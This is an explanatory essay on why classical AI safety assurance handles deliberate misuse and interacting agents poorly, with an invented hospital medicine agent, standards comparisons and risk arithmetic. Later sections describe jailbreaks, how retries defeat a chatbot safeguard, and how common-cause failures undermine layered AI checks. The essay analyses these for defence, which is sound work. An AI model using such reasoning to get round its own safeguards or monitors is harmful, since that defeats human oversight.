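# Gaps in the safety assurance of AI: deliberate misuse and interacting autonomous agents

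## What safety assurance is and what it takes for granted

Safety assurance means giving people justified confidence that a system is safe enough to use. Manufacturers of aircraft and medical devices, and operators of railways and nuclear plants, do this both before and after a system enters service, often under a regulator. The methods developed around accidents caused by equipment failures, design flaws or operator mistakes. Engineers now apply the same methods to systems that contain artificial intelligence (AI), including self-driving cars and agents (AI systems that plan, act and respond to the results with little human direction).

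Safety assurance methods are poorly suited to two sources of harm. One is deliberate misuse, in which someone who intends harm uses a system that works as designed. The other is interaction, in which several agents together produce a harmful result even though each behaves acceptably. How serious these gaps are depends on the assumptions about the world that the methods rely on.

### The process

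*Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) defines assuring a system as justifying the claim that it will not behave in certain harmful ways, or will do so very rarely, with "rarely" given as a number such as once in a million demands. *Assurance of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Systems* (2021), an introductory guide from Dstl, the British defence ministry's research laboratory, describes the purpose of assurance as helping decision makers understand how much confidence a system deserves. Assurance does not guarantee safety, and decision makers need more confidence when the risk, which combines the likelihood of a failure with its consequences, is higher. They also need more when exposure is greater, so thousands of systems in service for years require more evidence than a handful in use for a week.

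Industries have their own standards, but the assurance process has a common outline. Engineers first define the system and its operating context, meaning the conditions, users and surroundings for which they claim the system is safe. The same machine can be safe in one context and dangerous in another. *The Safety of Autonomy* (McDermid, Calinescu and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a humanoid robot that may be physically identical in a retirement home and a factory, while the dangers and remedies differ.

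The next step is to search for hazards, which are states of the system that can lead to harm. For example, a train without working brakes is a hazard, and the harm is the collision that can result. In one common technique, the hazard and operability study (HAZOP), analysts consider what would happen if each output of the system were late, wrong or missing. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest that, for AI, analysts also need to consider possibilities such as that an output "is a lie" or "is biased".

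Engineers estimate the risk of each hazard and then remove or reduce it. If the hazard is fire, they take away fuel and sources of ignition where they can, and otherwise add a suppression system. The suppression system may itself fail, so they analyse that hazard too. This process produces safety requirements precise enough to check. *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) reproduces a set for a satellite that detects wildfires with a neural network. The alert service must place a fire within 200 metres of its true position, inform the emergency services within three hours of the fire's start, and identify 95% of the active fires that the instrument captures. It must also raise no more false alarms than the existing service, which averages 52 a month. Each figure addresses one of two hazards, which are that the emergency services miss a fire or that they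 go to one that does not exist.

Evidence that the system meets its requirements comes from tests, simulations, mathematical proofs and records of how the developers worked. Engineers call this verification, and they call checking that the requirements were the right ones validation. Dstl advises assessors to look for evidence against the system too, since a team that has found none has probably not looked hard enough. The engineers then write an argument connecting the evidence to the claim of safety, and they keep monitoring the system once it is in use. The makers of a self-driving car, for example, might count how often it comes within a metre of a pedestrian. If that happens often, they know before anyone gets hurt that some part of the argument is weak.

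### The safety case

UK Defence Standard 00-56, as quoted by Habli and colleagues, describes a safety case as "a structured argument, supported by evidence". Its purpose is to show that the system is safe enough for one particular use in one particular setting. In practice, the people who write a safety case break one large claim into smaller ones until each rests on something a reviewer can inspect.

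The British nuclear industry adopted safety cases in 1965, in response to the 1957 Windscale reactor fire. The regulator now set goals instead of detailed rules, and the operator, who knew the plant best, had to show how it met those goals. Other British industries followed after disasters of their own: the King's Cross escalator fire of 1987, the Clapham rail crash and the Piper Alpha oil platform explosion of 1988, and the Grenfell Tower fire of 2017. All of these were accidents, and they determined the kind of question a safety case is written to answer.

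The review of the 2006 loss of a Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft found that safety cases can become mere paperwork. Habli and colleagues, who favour safety cases, concede that industries adopt them because they seem sensible, without conclusive evidence that they work. The same uncertainty applies to safety cases for AI.

### An invented example: a hospital's medicine-ordering agent

Suppose a hospital wants an agent to order medicines for one adult ward. The hospital, the agent and all the numbers are invented. The agent runs on a large language model, a neural network trained on text. It reads patients' records and doctors' notes, sends orders to the pharmacy and changes them when a laboratory result comes in. The operating context is a ward of thirty beds where staff identify themselves by badge and a pharmacist reviews every routine order. The ward also has a small emergency stock in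 a locked cabinet that the agent controls. The operating context excludes children and chemotherapy.

The ward places 400 routine orders a day, or 1.46 million in ten years. The hospital decides it can tolerate one overdose reaching a patient in that time. If the pharmacist catches nine wrong doses out of ten, the agent may make ten such errors in 1.46 million orders, so the requirement becomes at most one error in 146,000 orders.

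| Hazard | Safety requirement | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| An order above the patient's safe maximum dose is in the pharmacy queue | The agent shall send such an order no more than once in 146,000 orders | Replay of past orders with planted errors; two pharmacists' review of the dose limits |
| An order is open for a medicine to which the patient is allergic | The agent shall check the allergy record before every order and refer the order to a doctor if the record is blank | Tests on missing, misspelt and contradictory records; an audit of how fully staff complete them |
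| An urgent medicine is locked away because the record shows no prescription | The agent shall unlock emergency stock within one minute of a nurse's request and ask the doctor for the prescription afterwards | Timed emergency drills; observation of how staff order medicines at night |

Real wards have a hazard similar to the locked cabinet. Habli and colleagues describe a model of how intensive-care staff give intravenous drugs. The official procedure requires a written prescription first, but in an emergency a doctor may tell the nurse to give the drug before the prescription is written. Software that required the prescription first would prevent an adjustment that staff rely on.

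They also report a case in which researchers changed a model's training to reduce a clinical hazard. A system for treating sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, had learned to recommend doses of vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure. A sudden change of dose can do serious harm, and the system recommended a large jump in 35% of cases, compared with 3% for clinicians treating the same patients. The researchers then changed the inputs and added a penalty for large jumps to the training objective, and the rate fell to 8%. This is still well over twice the clinicians' rate, and a safety case would have to justify it.

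### Four assumptions

The hospital's safety case could satisfy a careful reviewer and still depend on four assumptions.

Safety assurance assumes that harm is accidental. The estimate that the pharmacist catches nine errors in ten applies to slips, which nobody has disguised. Habli and colleagues acknowledge that safety work has historically concentrated on accidental harm.

Safety assurance assumes that engineers can describe the context in which a system will operate. Bloomfield and Rushby say that engineers' assumptions about the environment are often the most difficult and error-prone part of the whole process, even for conventional systems. An autonomous system's environment may be complex, changing and only partly observable.

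Safety assurance assumes that engineers understand the design well enough to explain why it will behave safely in cases they have not tested. A programmer can do this for a few lines of code that compare a dose with a limit, but nobody can do it in the same way for a large language model.

Classical assurance also assumes that an assessor can judge the system by itself, with the pharmacy, the wholesaler and everyone else's software as a fixed background. Its hazard analysis is meant to cover unexpected interactions among parts that each work as intended, and Bloomfield and Rushby list disasters of this type, from Three Mile Island to the banking collapse of 2008. But the analysis covers only what is inside the boundary the engineers have drawn, and they trace many such failures to a boundary that was too narrow.

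Deliberate misuse breaks the assumption that harm is accidental. Suppose a nurse on the ward steals opioids by using her own badge, requesting ordinary doses for patients with no allergies, and describing each request as urgent. The rule about emergency stock, which is meant to protect patients from delay, makes the theft easy. Verification would find nothing wrong, because the agent meets every requirement in the table. The fault is one of validation, because no requirement addresses a person who wants the agent to do its job for a bad purpose. A fuller description of the ward would not help much by itself, since the original description already included the nurse as an authorised user.

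Interaction between agents breaks the assumption that an assessor can judge a system in isolation. Suppose neighbouring hospitals run similar agents, and each agent orders a little extra when a delivery is late. The wholesaler's agent treats the extra orders as rising demand and rations supplies. More deliveries then arrive late or short, so the hospitals' agents order still more, and one hospital's ward runs out of an antibiotic even though every agent has kept within its own requirements. That hospital could add "shortage" to its list of hazards, but the cause lies in how the agents respond to one another, and its assessor can examine only one of them.

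Both problems also make the assumption about context harder to rely on. A person who intends harm can deliberately use a system outside its stated conditions, and other agents are part of the system's surroundings and change in response to what it does.

### Whether classical assurance survives machine learning

The remaining assumption, that engineers understand the design, has divided specialists for reasons that have little to do with either misuse or interaction.

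McDermid and colleagues at the University of York argue that existing safety processes still work for autonomous systems if engineers supplement them. Their own process for such systems, SACE, has eight phases, most of which have a counterpart in the outline above. Two of the additions are a "safe operating concept", which describes how the system is to stay safe in normal and abnormal conditions, and a phase that covers what it should do when it is outside its intended context and no human can sensibly take over. A companion process, AMLAS, deals with learned components and asks developers to justify their training data, training method and tests. Developers have applied AMLAS to the wildfire satellite, to decision support in healthcare and, without help from the people who devised it, to an emergency brake that protects pedestrians. These applications show that engineers can carry out the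 process, but not how rarely the resulting systems fail. McDermid and colleagues acknowledge that their approach is not precise about the level of evidence a safety case needs.

Bloomfield and Rushby begin by calculating how much testing it would take to show that a system rarely fails. An airliner's critical systems must not fail more than about once in a billion (10⁹) hours. If engineers know only that a system has run for *n* hours without failure, the chance that it will run for another *n* without failure is only about even. Testing alone would therefore take around a billion hours, or 115,000 years, and more than a century even with a thousand copies running at once.

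Aircraft can be certified because engineers have also examined the design and have grounds to believe it has few or no faults. If they are 95% confident that it has none, then *n* hours without failure support a prediction of roughly 10*n* more failure-free hours. A new type also starts with a small fleet, so the first year of service might require confidence for only 100,000 hours, which 10,000 hours of testing can supply. Each year of operation then provides evidence for the next.

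Developers of machine learning systems lack this head start. Training adjusts millions or billions of numerical weights until the network performs well on its examples, and the developers hope that it will treat similar cases similarly. Without an explanation of why it should, they have no basis for the 95%. In the invented hospital, after 146,000 faultless test orders, the chance that the next 146,000 would also be faultless would be at most 50%. Bloomfield and Rushby conclude that engineers should trust learned components as little as possible and surround them with simpler systems that people can understand.

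Both positions keep the hazards, the requirements and the structured argument, but they differ over how much credit a developer may claim for evidence about training and testing. How much this matters depends on the failure rate that the application demands. Ordinary testing can check whether a detector finds 95% of fires, so the York methods look adequate for such a system. A rate of one overdose in 146,000 orders is much harder to demonstrate, and in that case Bloomfield and Rushby's position is stronger. The hospital would do well to enforce the dose limit with conventional software, which the York process also permits.

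Settling this dispute would not close either gap, because a fully understood agent would still serve the nurse with the valid badge and could still take part in the shortage. McDermid and colleagues list cybersecurity among the issues still to be considered, but they don't mention deliberate misuse or interaction among many autonomous systems. Bloomfield and Rushby warn of bad actors who exploit advanced AI, and their research agenda also includes emergent behaviour, which arises from the interaction of parts and is found in no single part. But they concentrate on failures of AI components and ask the reader to keep the larger context in mind.

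A division of labour partly explains this. In *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety*, McDermid, Jia and Habli (2025) distinguish "downstream" safety, which mainly follows chains of cause and effect, from "upstream" safety, which concerns the capabilities of general-purpose models. According to Habli and colleagues, downstream work examines systems in specific contexts, while safety cases for the most advanced models focus on misuse by bad actors and treat the model apart from any particular deployment. Research on misuse has therefore mostly left out context, which has been studied mostly by people concerned with accidents.

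Dstl had raised both subjects by 2021, under separate headings in its guide. For autonomous systems that share an environment but weren't designed to work together, Dstl asks which one should change if each works well alone and problems appear only in combination, and says there are no good answers yet. The guide's pages on adversaries deal mainly with attacks on the system, such as corrupted training data and doctored inputs that make an algorithm give wrong outputs. Elsewhere, the guide treats an operator's willing misuse of a system to harm others as a question of legal responsibility. In the hospital case, that would allow someone to hold the nurse to account after the theft, but it would not require the agent to make the theft harder.

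## Accident, foreseeable misuse and deliberate misuse

The theft on the invented ward is deliberate misuse because the agent worked as designed and the nurse meant to steal. If the agent had been faulty or the nurse careless, engineers would classify the incident differently and, in many industries, apply a different standard.

### Four categories

Two questions separate the categories: whether the system works as its designers intended, and whether anyone intends harm.

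| | Nobody intends harm | Someone intends harm |
|---|---|---|
| The system does not work as it should | Malfunction | Attack on the system |
| The system works as designed | Foreseeable misuse | Deliberate misuse |

On the ward, the agent malfunctions if it reads 5 milligrams as 50. A doctor commits foreseeable misuse by approving the agent's queries unread at the end of a night shift. Foreseeable misuse is use outside the intended purpose that results from predictable human behaviour. An outsider attacks the system by altering laboratory results so that the agent orders the wrong drug. The nurse deliberately misuses the agent by using her own badge and inventing an emergency. She wants money and may not wish anyone ill, but "intending harm" has to include knowingly wronging someone for gain, because otherwise it would exclude most crime.

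Malfunction and foreseeable misuse together make up what most people call accidents, and the two often combine. In March 2018, an Uber test car in self-driving mode killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona. Habli and McDermid (2024), in *AI Safety*, recount that the driving software, which relied on machine learning, misjudged what she was and where she was going. It predicted the crash too late to avoid it. US accident investigators nevertheless named the human operator's failure to monitor the road and the automated system as the probable cause. That lapse was foreseeable, because people who supervise a machine that usually works tend to stop watching it.

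### Why accident and malice belong to different professions

McDermid (2025) writes in *AI Safety and Security* that safety engineering began in the 1950s and cyber security, which at first focused on communications, in the 1960s. He adds that specialists have long known that a security weakness can endanger people, but that the two disciplines have not integrated well.

Habli and McDermid distinguish safety from security by intent, defining safety as freedom from accidental harm and security as protection from malicious harm. The two professions developed separate methods. Safety engineers use hazard analysis, while security engineers draw attack trees, which start from an attacker's goal and branch into the ways of reaching it. Habli and McDermid consider it counterproductive to stop at this distinction, since a malicious act can create an ordinary safety hazard. For example, someone who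 puts small stickers on a stop sign can make an autonomous car misread it and risk a collision. They want the two professions to work from a shared notion of risk.

The sticker is an attack on the system, and both professions can recognise it as a problem. Deliberate misuse is harder to place. Its malice suggests it belongs to security, but much of a security engineer's work is finding and closing ways in, and the person misusing the system does not need to break into anything.

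### Where the standards draw the line

Most international safety standards follow *Safety aspects* (2014), known as Guide 51, which the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) issue for committees that write standards. Guide 51 defines reasonably foreseeable misuse as use "in a way not intended by the supplier" that can result from "readily predictable human behaviour". This covers the behaviour of all types of users, including children, elderly people and people with disabilities. Committees must consider such misuse alongside the intended use, even if the supplier thinks customers are using the product wrongly.

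Guide 51's definition of *reasonably foreseeable misuse* has hardly changed since the 1999 edition, whose wording survives in a 2013 entry in Electropedia, the IEC's online vocabulary. The definition contains nothing about intent, so on a plain reading it would cover theft from a drugs cabinet, which is readily predictable.

*Basic elements for a common understanding of use conditions in standards* (2021), by a working group of the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC, defines foreseeable misuse more narrowly. It limits the term to use in good faith that results from "lawful and readily predictable human behavior". The user may deliberately depart from the instructions, but not in order to break the law. The group classes use in bad faith, and any use that the user fully knows to be unlawful, as "abuse". It concludes that neither standards writers nor manufacturers need to take abuse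 into account, except in certain areas such as security. The document is non-binding guidance, but it makes explicit a rule that Guide 51 leaves open. Under this rule, a manufacturer may disregard a use that everyone can predict because that use is a crime.

Medical standards draw a similar line in different words. The Institute for Standardization of Serbia reproduces a version of the medical device definition of *reasonably foreseeable misuse*, with a note that such misuse can be intentional or unintentional. The Johner Institute, a consultancy for makers of medical devices, contrasts it with "abnormal use", such as sabotage, gross negligence and intentional disregard of safety information. One of its examples is a hospital technician who switches off the alarms on a respirator because they are distracting. The technician means no harm, and anyone who has worked near an alarm could predict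 the behaviour. The category of abnormal use therefore includes not only sabotage but also some behaviour that a manufacturer could easily have planned for.

Car makers work with three standards. ISO 26262 covers hazards "caused by malfunctioning behaviour" of a vehicle's safety-related electrical and electronic systems, according to the listing of the 2018 edition by CSA Group, a Canadian standards body. A self-driving car can also be dangerous when nothing in it is faulty, because its sensors work too poorly in fog or because its designers never specified what it should do about a fallen tree. ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), covers these shortcomings of specification and performance. ISO/SAE 21434, *Road vehicles — Cybersecurity engineering* (2021), which ISO wrote with the engineers' association SAE International, covers attacks.

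ISO 21448 covers reasonably foreseeable misuse. It excludes faults covered by ISO 26262, cybersecurity threats, and "deliberate actions that clearly violate the system's intended use", which ISO calls feature abuse. This last exclusion is broader than it was in ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2019), a preliminary version that ISO has since withdrawn. That version defined feature abuse as "intentional alteration to the system operation", which suggests tampering. The 2022 wording applies to a driver who aims an unmodified car at a crowd, whereas the 2019 wording did not obviously do so. ISO now lists the standard for revision, so the exclusion may change again.

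IEC 61508, the general standard for electronic safety systems in industry, is the main exception to this pattern. *Cybersecurity in IEC 61508:2010 and IEC 61511:2016*, a chapter that collects the security clauses of both standards, reproduces the relevant text. Engineers "shall" identify hazards under all reasonably foreseeable circumstances, expressly including "malevolent or unauthorised action". This is wide enough to cover an authorised operator who uses a working plant to hurt people. If the malevolent action amounts to a security threat, engineers "should" analyse the threat, and then "should" analyse the system's vulnerabilities in order to write security requirements. These later steps are only recommendations, because standards use "shall" for requirements and "should" for recommendations. According to the chapter, IEC 61508 requires no specific protective action. It also does not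 apply to medical systems, and car makers use ISO 26262 instead, so it would govern neither the ward's agent nor a robotaxi.

### The definition in the EU AI Act

The AI Act, the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence, adopts and extends the idea of foreseeable misuse. Under Article 3(13), in the European Commission's *Article 3*, a use counts as reasonably foreseeable misuse only if it departs from the system's "intended purpose" and may result from either "reasonably foreseeable human behaviour" or "interaction with other systems, including other AI systems". Each phrase affects what a provider, the company that supplies the system, has to consider.

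The provider determines the intended purpose through its instructions, advertising and technical documents. Suppose the supplier of the ward's agent describes the purpose as processing medicine requests from authorised staff. The nurse's requests then fit the purpose, and her theft is not misuse in the Act's sense. If the supplier instead writes "providing patients on the ward with the medicines they need", the theft is misuse. The broader description does not exempt the supplier from considering the theft, because the European Commission's *Article 9* also requires providers of high-risk systems to analyse the foreseeable risks of intended use. But the theft then belongs in a different part of the analysis and is easier to miss.

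The phrase about human behaviour contains neither "lawful" nor "good faith". *Risk Management System*, a guide to Article 9 for engineers, therefore takes the Act to require an assessment of use outside the intended purpose, "for example by a malicious actor". A provider that relied on the CEN and CENELEC guidance would reach the opposite conclusion. The wider reading fits the text better, though the text does not specify how much malice a provider should foresee. *Risk without borders*, an analysis by the Elcano Royal Institute, a Spanish think tank, criticises the phrase as open to many interpretations and expects companies to exploit this. It cites OpenAI's argument in court that a person's use of ChatGPT for self-harm was, among other things, "unforeseeable use".

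The Act's words about interaction have no counterpart in Guide 51, where only human behaviour can lead to misuse. They matter when one program calls on another. Suppose the hospital installs a scheduling agent, and it begins to send the medicine agent requests from the children's ward, which the operating context excludes. The medicine agent is then being used outside its intended purpose, although no person decided that it should be, and the Act covers this case. The Act is less clear about the antibiotic shortage, because its definition of misuse requires a departure from the intended purpose, and every hospital used its agent exactly as the supplier intended. *Recital 65*, one of the explanatory paragraphs at the front of the Act, mentions risks that arise from interaction between a system and its environment. A careful provider could take that to include other hospitals' agents, but the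 term "misuse" would not help the provider find them.

### Five hard cases

A driver-assistance system steers and brakes while the driver is supposed to supervise. If the driver falls asleep, that is foreseeable misuse, which ISO 21448 covers, because it is predictable and the driver means no harm. Now suppose the driver hangs a weight on the steering wheel, so that the car registers a hand there, and then takes a nap. Under the distinctions in the table, this is still foreseeable misuse, because makers can predict it and the driver still means no harm. But he has acted deliberately and clearly against the intended use, so a car maker could classify the nap as feature abuse and leave it out of the safety analysis. Treating it as foreseeable misuse is the better engineering decision, since many drivers want to look away from the road and a maker can design a monitor that is harder to fool.

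Suppose a pedestrian blocks a robotaxi for fun and the car stops, as it should. The definitions of misuse fit this case badly because they concern the use of a product, and the pedestrian isn't using the taxi in any ordinary sense. Guide 51's note on predictable behaviour refers to "all types of users" and leaves out bystanders. An engineer should still treat him as part of the operating context, because a car stopped in a fast lane is a hazard whatever the reason. Since he wants amusement and not injury, the case is closest to foreseeable misuse. If he stops the car so that a friend can rob the passenger, it becomes deliberate misuse. The car behaves the same way in both cases, and its sensors might record no difference until the friend appears.

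A hacker who takes over a car's steering attacks the system, so the security standard, ISO/SAE 21434, applies. A driver who runs people down in his own unmodified car commits deliberate misuse, which none of the three car standards covers. It involves no fault, so ISO 26262 doesn't apply, and no intrusion, so ISO/SAE 21434 doesn't either, while ISO 21448 excludes feature abuse. This gap seems less reasonable for a driverless taxi than for an ordinary car, where the driver controls everything and the maker can do little. If someone gives the taxi a dangerous package and an address, the taxi drives perfectly, and only the company that operates it is in a position to notice anything during the journey.

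A nurse who wants to sell medicine could add a little to many routine orders instead of inventing emergencies. This is deliberate misuse, and whether the supplier has to consider it depends on which document the supplier follows. Guide 51 would include it as predictable behaviour. The medical definition allows for intentional misuse, but the CEN and CENELEC group would exclude this case because the nurse knows she is breaking the law. Small over-orders are also hard to tell from honest caution, because a colleague who keeps a few spare doses for a busy weekend produces the same records until the stolen medicine leaves the building.

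If a user asks for help with a weapon and a chatbot that was not designed to refuse gives it, the system has worked as designed and the case is deliberate misuse. Developers usually train chatbots to refuse such requests, and users respond with jailbreaks, which are prompts worded to get past the refusal. A successful jailbreak is both an attack on the system, because it makes a safeguard fail, and deliberate misuse, because the attacker wants the help that the safeguard was meant to block. The developer needs to know which case occurred, because a chatbot that was never meant to refuse needs a new requirement, while a jailbroken one needs a stronger safeguard.

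Intended purpose is also of little help with general-purpose models, which have so many legitimate uses that their providers can hardly list them. For the most capable of these models, the AI Act uses a separate concept, systemic risk, which includes foreseeable harm to public health and public security regardless of intended purpose. The Elcano Royal Institute considers the result limited because, for biological and chemical weapons, it finds only generic provisions on risk management and incident reporting.

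### Whether security standards already cover malice

Defenders can argue that the exclusions are a division of labour. A safety engineer working from ISO 21448, which excludes malice, relies on a colleague who works from ISO/SAE 21434, just as she relies on another for faults. A single standard covering everything would be unmanageable, and each speciality has methods that take years to learn. The argument is strengthened by the fact that the same ISO subcommittee is responsible for both standards and was in a good position to prevent gaps between them.

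The text of ISO 21448 suggests that the subcommittee did not consider feature abuse a cybersecurity threat. The list of exclusions has separate entries for faults, cybersecurity threats and feature abuse, and the last would have been unnecessary if cybersecurity threats included feature abuse. The entry for faults names the standard that covers them, but the list names no other standard that covers feature abuse.

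ISO/SAE 21434 covers some harm to third parties, so the common reply to the division of labour, that security standards protect the system from attackers and do nothing for third parties whom a user wants to hurt, is only partly right. The standard defines cybersecurity as sufficient protection of assets, or things of value, against threat scenarios. A threat scenario is a possible cause of the compromise of an asset's cybersecurity properties, such as the confidentiality, integrity or availability of data or a function. Such a compromise can lead to a damage scenario, an adverse consequence that involves the vehicle and affects a road user. Pedestrians and cyclists are road users, so if a hacker disables a car's brakes and the car hits a cyclist, the injury is the kind of harm the standard requires engineers to estimate.

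Harm to a third party therefore counts, but only when it results from a compromise, as when a hacker damages the integrity of the braking function and a cyclist is hurt. If a driver steers into the same cyclist, an analyst will find no compromised properties, because the engine, steering and brakes all respond to the person entitled to control them.

The ISO/SAE definitions are broad enough that an analyst could still apply them to misuse by the driver. The standard defines a cybersecurity property as any attribute "that can be worth protecting", and names confidentiality, integrity and availability only as examples. It defines a weakness as a defect or characteristic that can lead to undesirable behaviour, and gives a missing requirement as one example. So one could declare "responds only to lawful commands" to be a property of the car and the absence of such a requirement to be a weakness.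 But the rest of the method would be of little use. Engineers rate a risk partly by how easily an attacker could carry out the attack, and a driver can always do it very easily. The standard also recommends layers of controls, so that a second can contain an attacker who gets past the first, but these do not stop someone who starts inside all of them.

Industrial security standards have the same difficulty with insiders. The chapter on IEC 61508 reports that security experts regard authorised employees who intend harm as one of the greatest threats. IEC 61511, the related standard for process plants, requires operators to control access to sensitive systems but does not specify who should have it. The chapter gives the example of a plant's own security guards, who can patrol in pairs to watch each other, but when one sits at a keyboard, his partner cannot necessarily see what he is doing.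 Access control separates people who have permission from people who don't. A fingerprint reader could stop the nurse if she used a colleague's stolen badge, but she would pass the check with her own.

Even a security standard that explicitly addresses malice can have gaps. IEC TS 63074, a specification on security for the control systems that keep machinery safe, concentrates on intentional malicious actions. But according to a catalogue entry, iTeh Standards' *Safety of machinery* (2023), its scope excludes intentional manipulation of hardware, such as rewiring, and foreseeable misuse that physically bypasses the safety system. It therefore covers neither a worker who wires around a guard switch to speed up production nor a saboteur who does so to injure the next shift.

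The Elcano Royal Institute finds the same imbalance in the AI Act. It distinguishes malicious use, in which someone uses an AI system's capabilities against other people, from "malicious abuse", in which someone exploits weaknesses in the AI system itself. On cyberattacks, it concludes that the Act deals mainly with abuse, because it requires high-risk systems to withstand attackers but largely leaves out attackers who use AI against others. The institute attributes this to legislators not wanting to prohibit fraud and computer intrusion twice, since both were crimes before AI existed. It objects that AI makes such crimes easier and more attractive, so the prospect of prosecution deters fewer people. This is a general argument, and the institute offers no measurements of deterrence. Even a successful prosecution generally comes after the harm, as it would for the nurse.

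The division of labour therefore works for attacks that break the system but largely fails to cover misuse of a system that works. This does little damage for many products, because the manufacturer has no practical means of preventing abuse. A knife maker, for example, cannot tell which buyers intend to hurt someone, and a standard that required it to try would achieve nothing. But an AI agent reads every request, which gives its supplier a way to detect abuse. The supplier of the ward's agent could have it compare each nurse's emergencies with those of her colleagues and send the outliers to a pharmacist. If the supplier treats abuse as somebody else's responsibility, nobody will consider whether that check is worth having.

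## Why an intelligent adversary upsets the usual risk calculation

The supplier of the ward's agent could add a safeguard, a measure that prevents, detects or limits deliberate misuse. To decide whether the safeguard is good enough, an engineer would normally test it, count how often it fails and use that rate to calculate the risk. This works for accidents, but the result can be badly wrong when a nurse is trying to steal opioids, even if the engineer counted the failures correctly.

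### The argument

The argument has four premises:

1. Engineers calculate the risk of a hazard from its likelihood and its severity, often by multiplying the two.
2. They estimate the likelihood from how often components fail, or how often a dangerous situation arises in ordinary use.
3. An adversary picks the situations in which the system fails, tries again after a failure and adapts when the defence changes.
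4. The adversary's choices therefore determine how often those situations arise.

A failure rate measured in ordinary use therefore puts no upper limit on the risk from deliberate misuse. Suppose honest nurses on the ward wrongly mark one request in 500 as urgent. The hospital can use this figure to estimate how many doses leave the emergency cabinet without good reason, but not to predict how many false emergencies a nurse will invent if she decides to steal.

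Severity also rises, because an honest mistake might release a cheap antibiotic or an opioid, while the thief asks only for opioids. Since she raises likelihood and severity together, multiplying their averages underestimates the risk.

*How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts* (Brown and Cox, 2011) points out that adversaries can also choose when to attack. Suppose an attack's chance of success varies evenly between 0 and 100% from day to day. Against the same system, someone who attacks on a random day succeeds half the time, while someone who waits for a day when the chance is at least 90% succeeds about 95% of the time, after an average wait of ten days.

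### Retries

Suppose a chatbot's safeguard fails on one harmful request in 10,000, and attempts are independent. The chance that it blocks 10,000 attempts in a row is 0.9999^10,000, or about 37%, so an adversary who makes that many attempts has about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. The chance of success reaches 50% after about 6,900 attempts and 95% after about 30,000.

If the chatbot received one harmful request a month, the company could expect a failure about once in 830 years. Someone who sends a request every ten seconds makes 10,000 attempts in 28 hours.

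Real attempts are seldom independent, which can help either side. If the adversary keeps sending variants of a request that the safeguard reliably blocks, the ten-thousandth may have no better chance than the first. But an adversary who learns from each refusal needs fewer attempts. If exactly one of 10,000 possible requests gets through, someone who tries each once will certainly find it, after about 5,000 attempts on average. That person can then reuse the request, which raises the safeguard's failure rate against them from one in 10,000 to close to 100%.

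Developers can try to find the failures first, but they may need far more effort than the attacker. Anderson, in *Why Information Security is Hard* (2001), imagines software with a million bugs, each of which takes on average a billion hours of testing to appear. An attacker who tests for 1,000 hours a year finds about one bug in that year. A defender tests for ten million hours, and Anderson puts the chance that the defender has found the attacker's bug at 10%. His assumptions imply 1%, which strengthens his point.

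Anderson's example concerns attacks on the system, but the same arithmetic applies to any safeguard with very many different weaknesses. He suggests some remedies, such as finding a single fix that removes a whole class of bugs, or making the security-critical part small enough to search thoroughly. The second resembles Bloomfield and Rushby's advice on learned components.

### Layers and common causes

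Engineers often deal with an unreliable protection by adding another. If two layers each fail 1% of the time and their failures are independent, both fail 0.01% of the time. If one cause defeats both, they can fail together up to 1% of the time. At 1%, an adversary would need 100 independent attempts for a 63% chance of success, instead of 10,000.

Even a modest overlap removes most of the benefit. If one-tenth of each layer's failures come from a cause that also defeats the other layer, the two fail together about 0.11% of the time, eleven times the rate for independent layers. The shared cause accounts for more than nine-tenths of those joint failures.

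Engineers call it a common-cause failure when one cause defeats several protections at once. In *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety*, McDermid, Jia and Habli give a flood and a loss of cooling as examples, and they expect similar problems in AI. Two models trained on the same data will probably have similar limitations, and so may a product and its guard if developers adapted both from one underlying model. They therefore doubt safety arguments that rely on one AI system to show that another is safe.

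On the hypothetical ward, the nurse can bypass both the prior prescription and the pharmacist's review by marking an opioid request as urgent, even if the doctor and pharmacist make no mistakes. An engineer who studied honest mistakes in routine orders could reasonably find that doctors' and pharmacists' errors are independent and multiply their rates, but the result would not account for this bypass.

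A shared cause that seldom arises in ordinary use can thus become an adversary's usual route. This problem also affects places much more heavily guarded than a hospital ward, such as US nuclear weapons sites. The National Research Council's study of security at those sites, *Understanding and Managing Risk in Security Systems* (2011), lists the interactions and dependencies among protective measures as one of three key shortcomings.

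### Whether effort can replace likelihood

Adversaries have limited skill, money and patience, so one could measure how much effort a successful attack takes instead of how likely it is. Littlewood, Brocklehurst and colleagues (1993), in *Towards operational measures of computer security*, argue that a measure of security should reflect a system's ability to resist attack, and that existing security levels at best reflect how extensive its safeguards are. In a follow-up with the same main title, Olovsson, Jonsson and colleagues (1995) ran two experiments to investigate the problems of measuring the effort and reward of an attack.

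A risk calculation could account for an adversary's effort by including limits on retries. Suppose the company running the chatbot closes an account after five refused requests. Each account then gives an adversary a 0.05% chance of success, so a breach takes 2,000 accounts on average. At $5 to set up each account, that costs an average of $10,000.

Detection can matter even more. Suppose each failed attempt has a 1% chance of alerting staff, who then stop the adversary permanently. The chance of succeeding before that happens is only about 1%, however patient the adversary is. But with 100 such adversaries, or one who can return under 100 identities, the chance that at least one attempt succeeds rises back to about 63%.

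Gaynor makes a related objection in *The worst truism in information security* to the view that defenders must leave no flaws for attackers to find. Isolating parts of a program can force an attacker to combine several flaws, scrambling stored passwords makes them less valuable to a thief, and monitoring limits how long an intruder can stay. Each of these measures makes an attack harder or less rewarding without removing a flaw.

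This objection refutes the claim that a determined attacker always wins, but it does not restore the original calculation, because the same cost deters some people and not others. A safeguard that costs $10,000 to defeat would stop most pranksters but not a well-funded criminal group, and that cost can fall sharply if someone publishes a working method. Effort is also a poor measure for insiders such as the nurse, who already has a badge and knows the procedure.

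### Past attacks and expert opinion

Past attacks provide some data on frequency, and experts can try to estimate what adversaries intend. Terrorism analysts came to disagree about whether this is enough. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the US Department of Homeland Security adopted probabilistic risk assessment, a method that originated in the study of nuclear reactor accidents. The department's version multiplied the probability of an attack by the probability that it would succeed and by the consequences of success.

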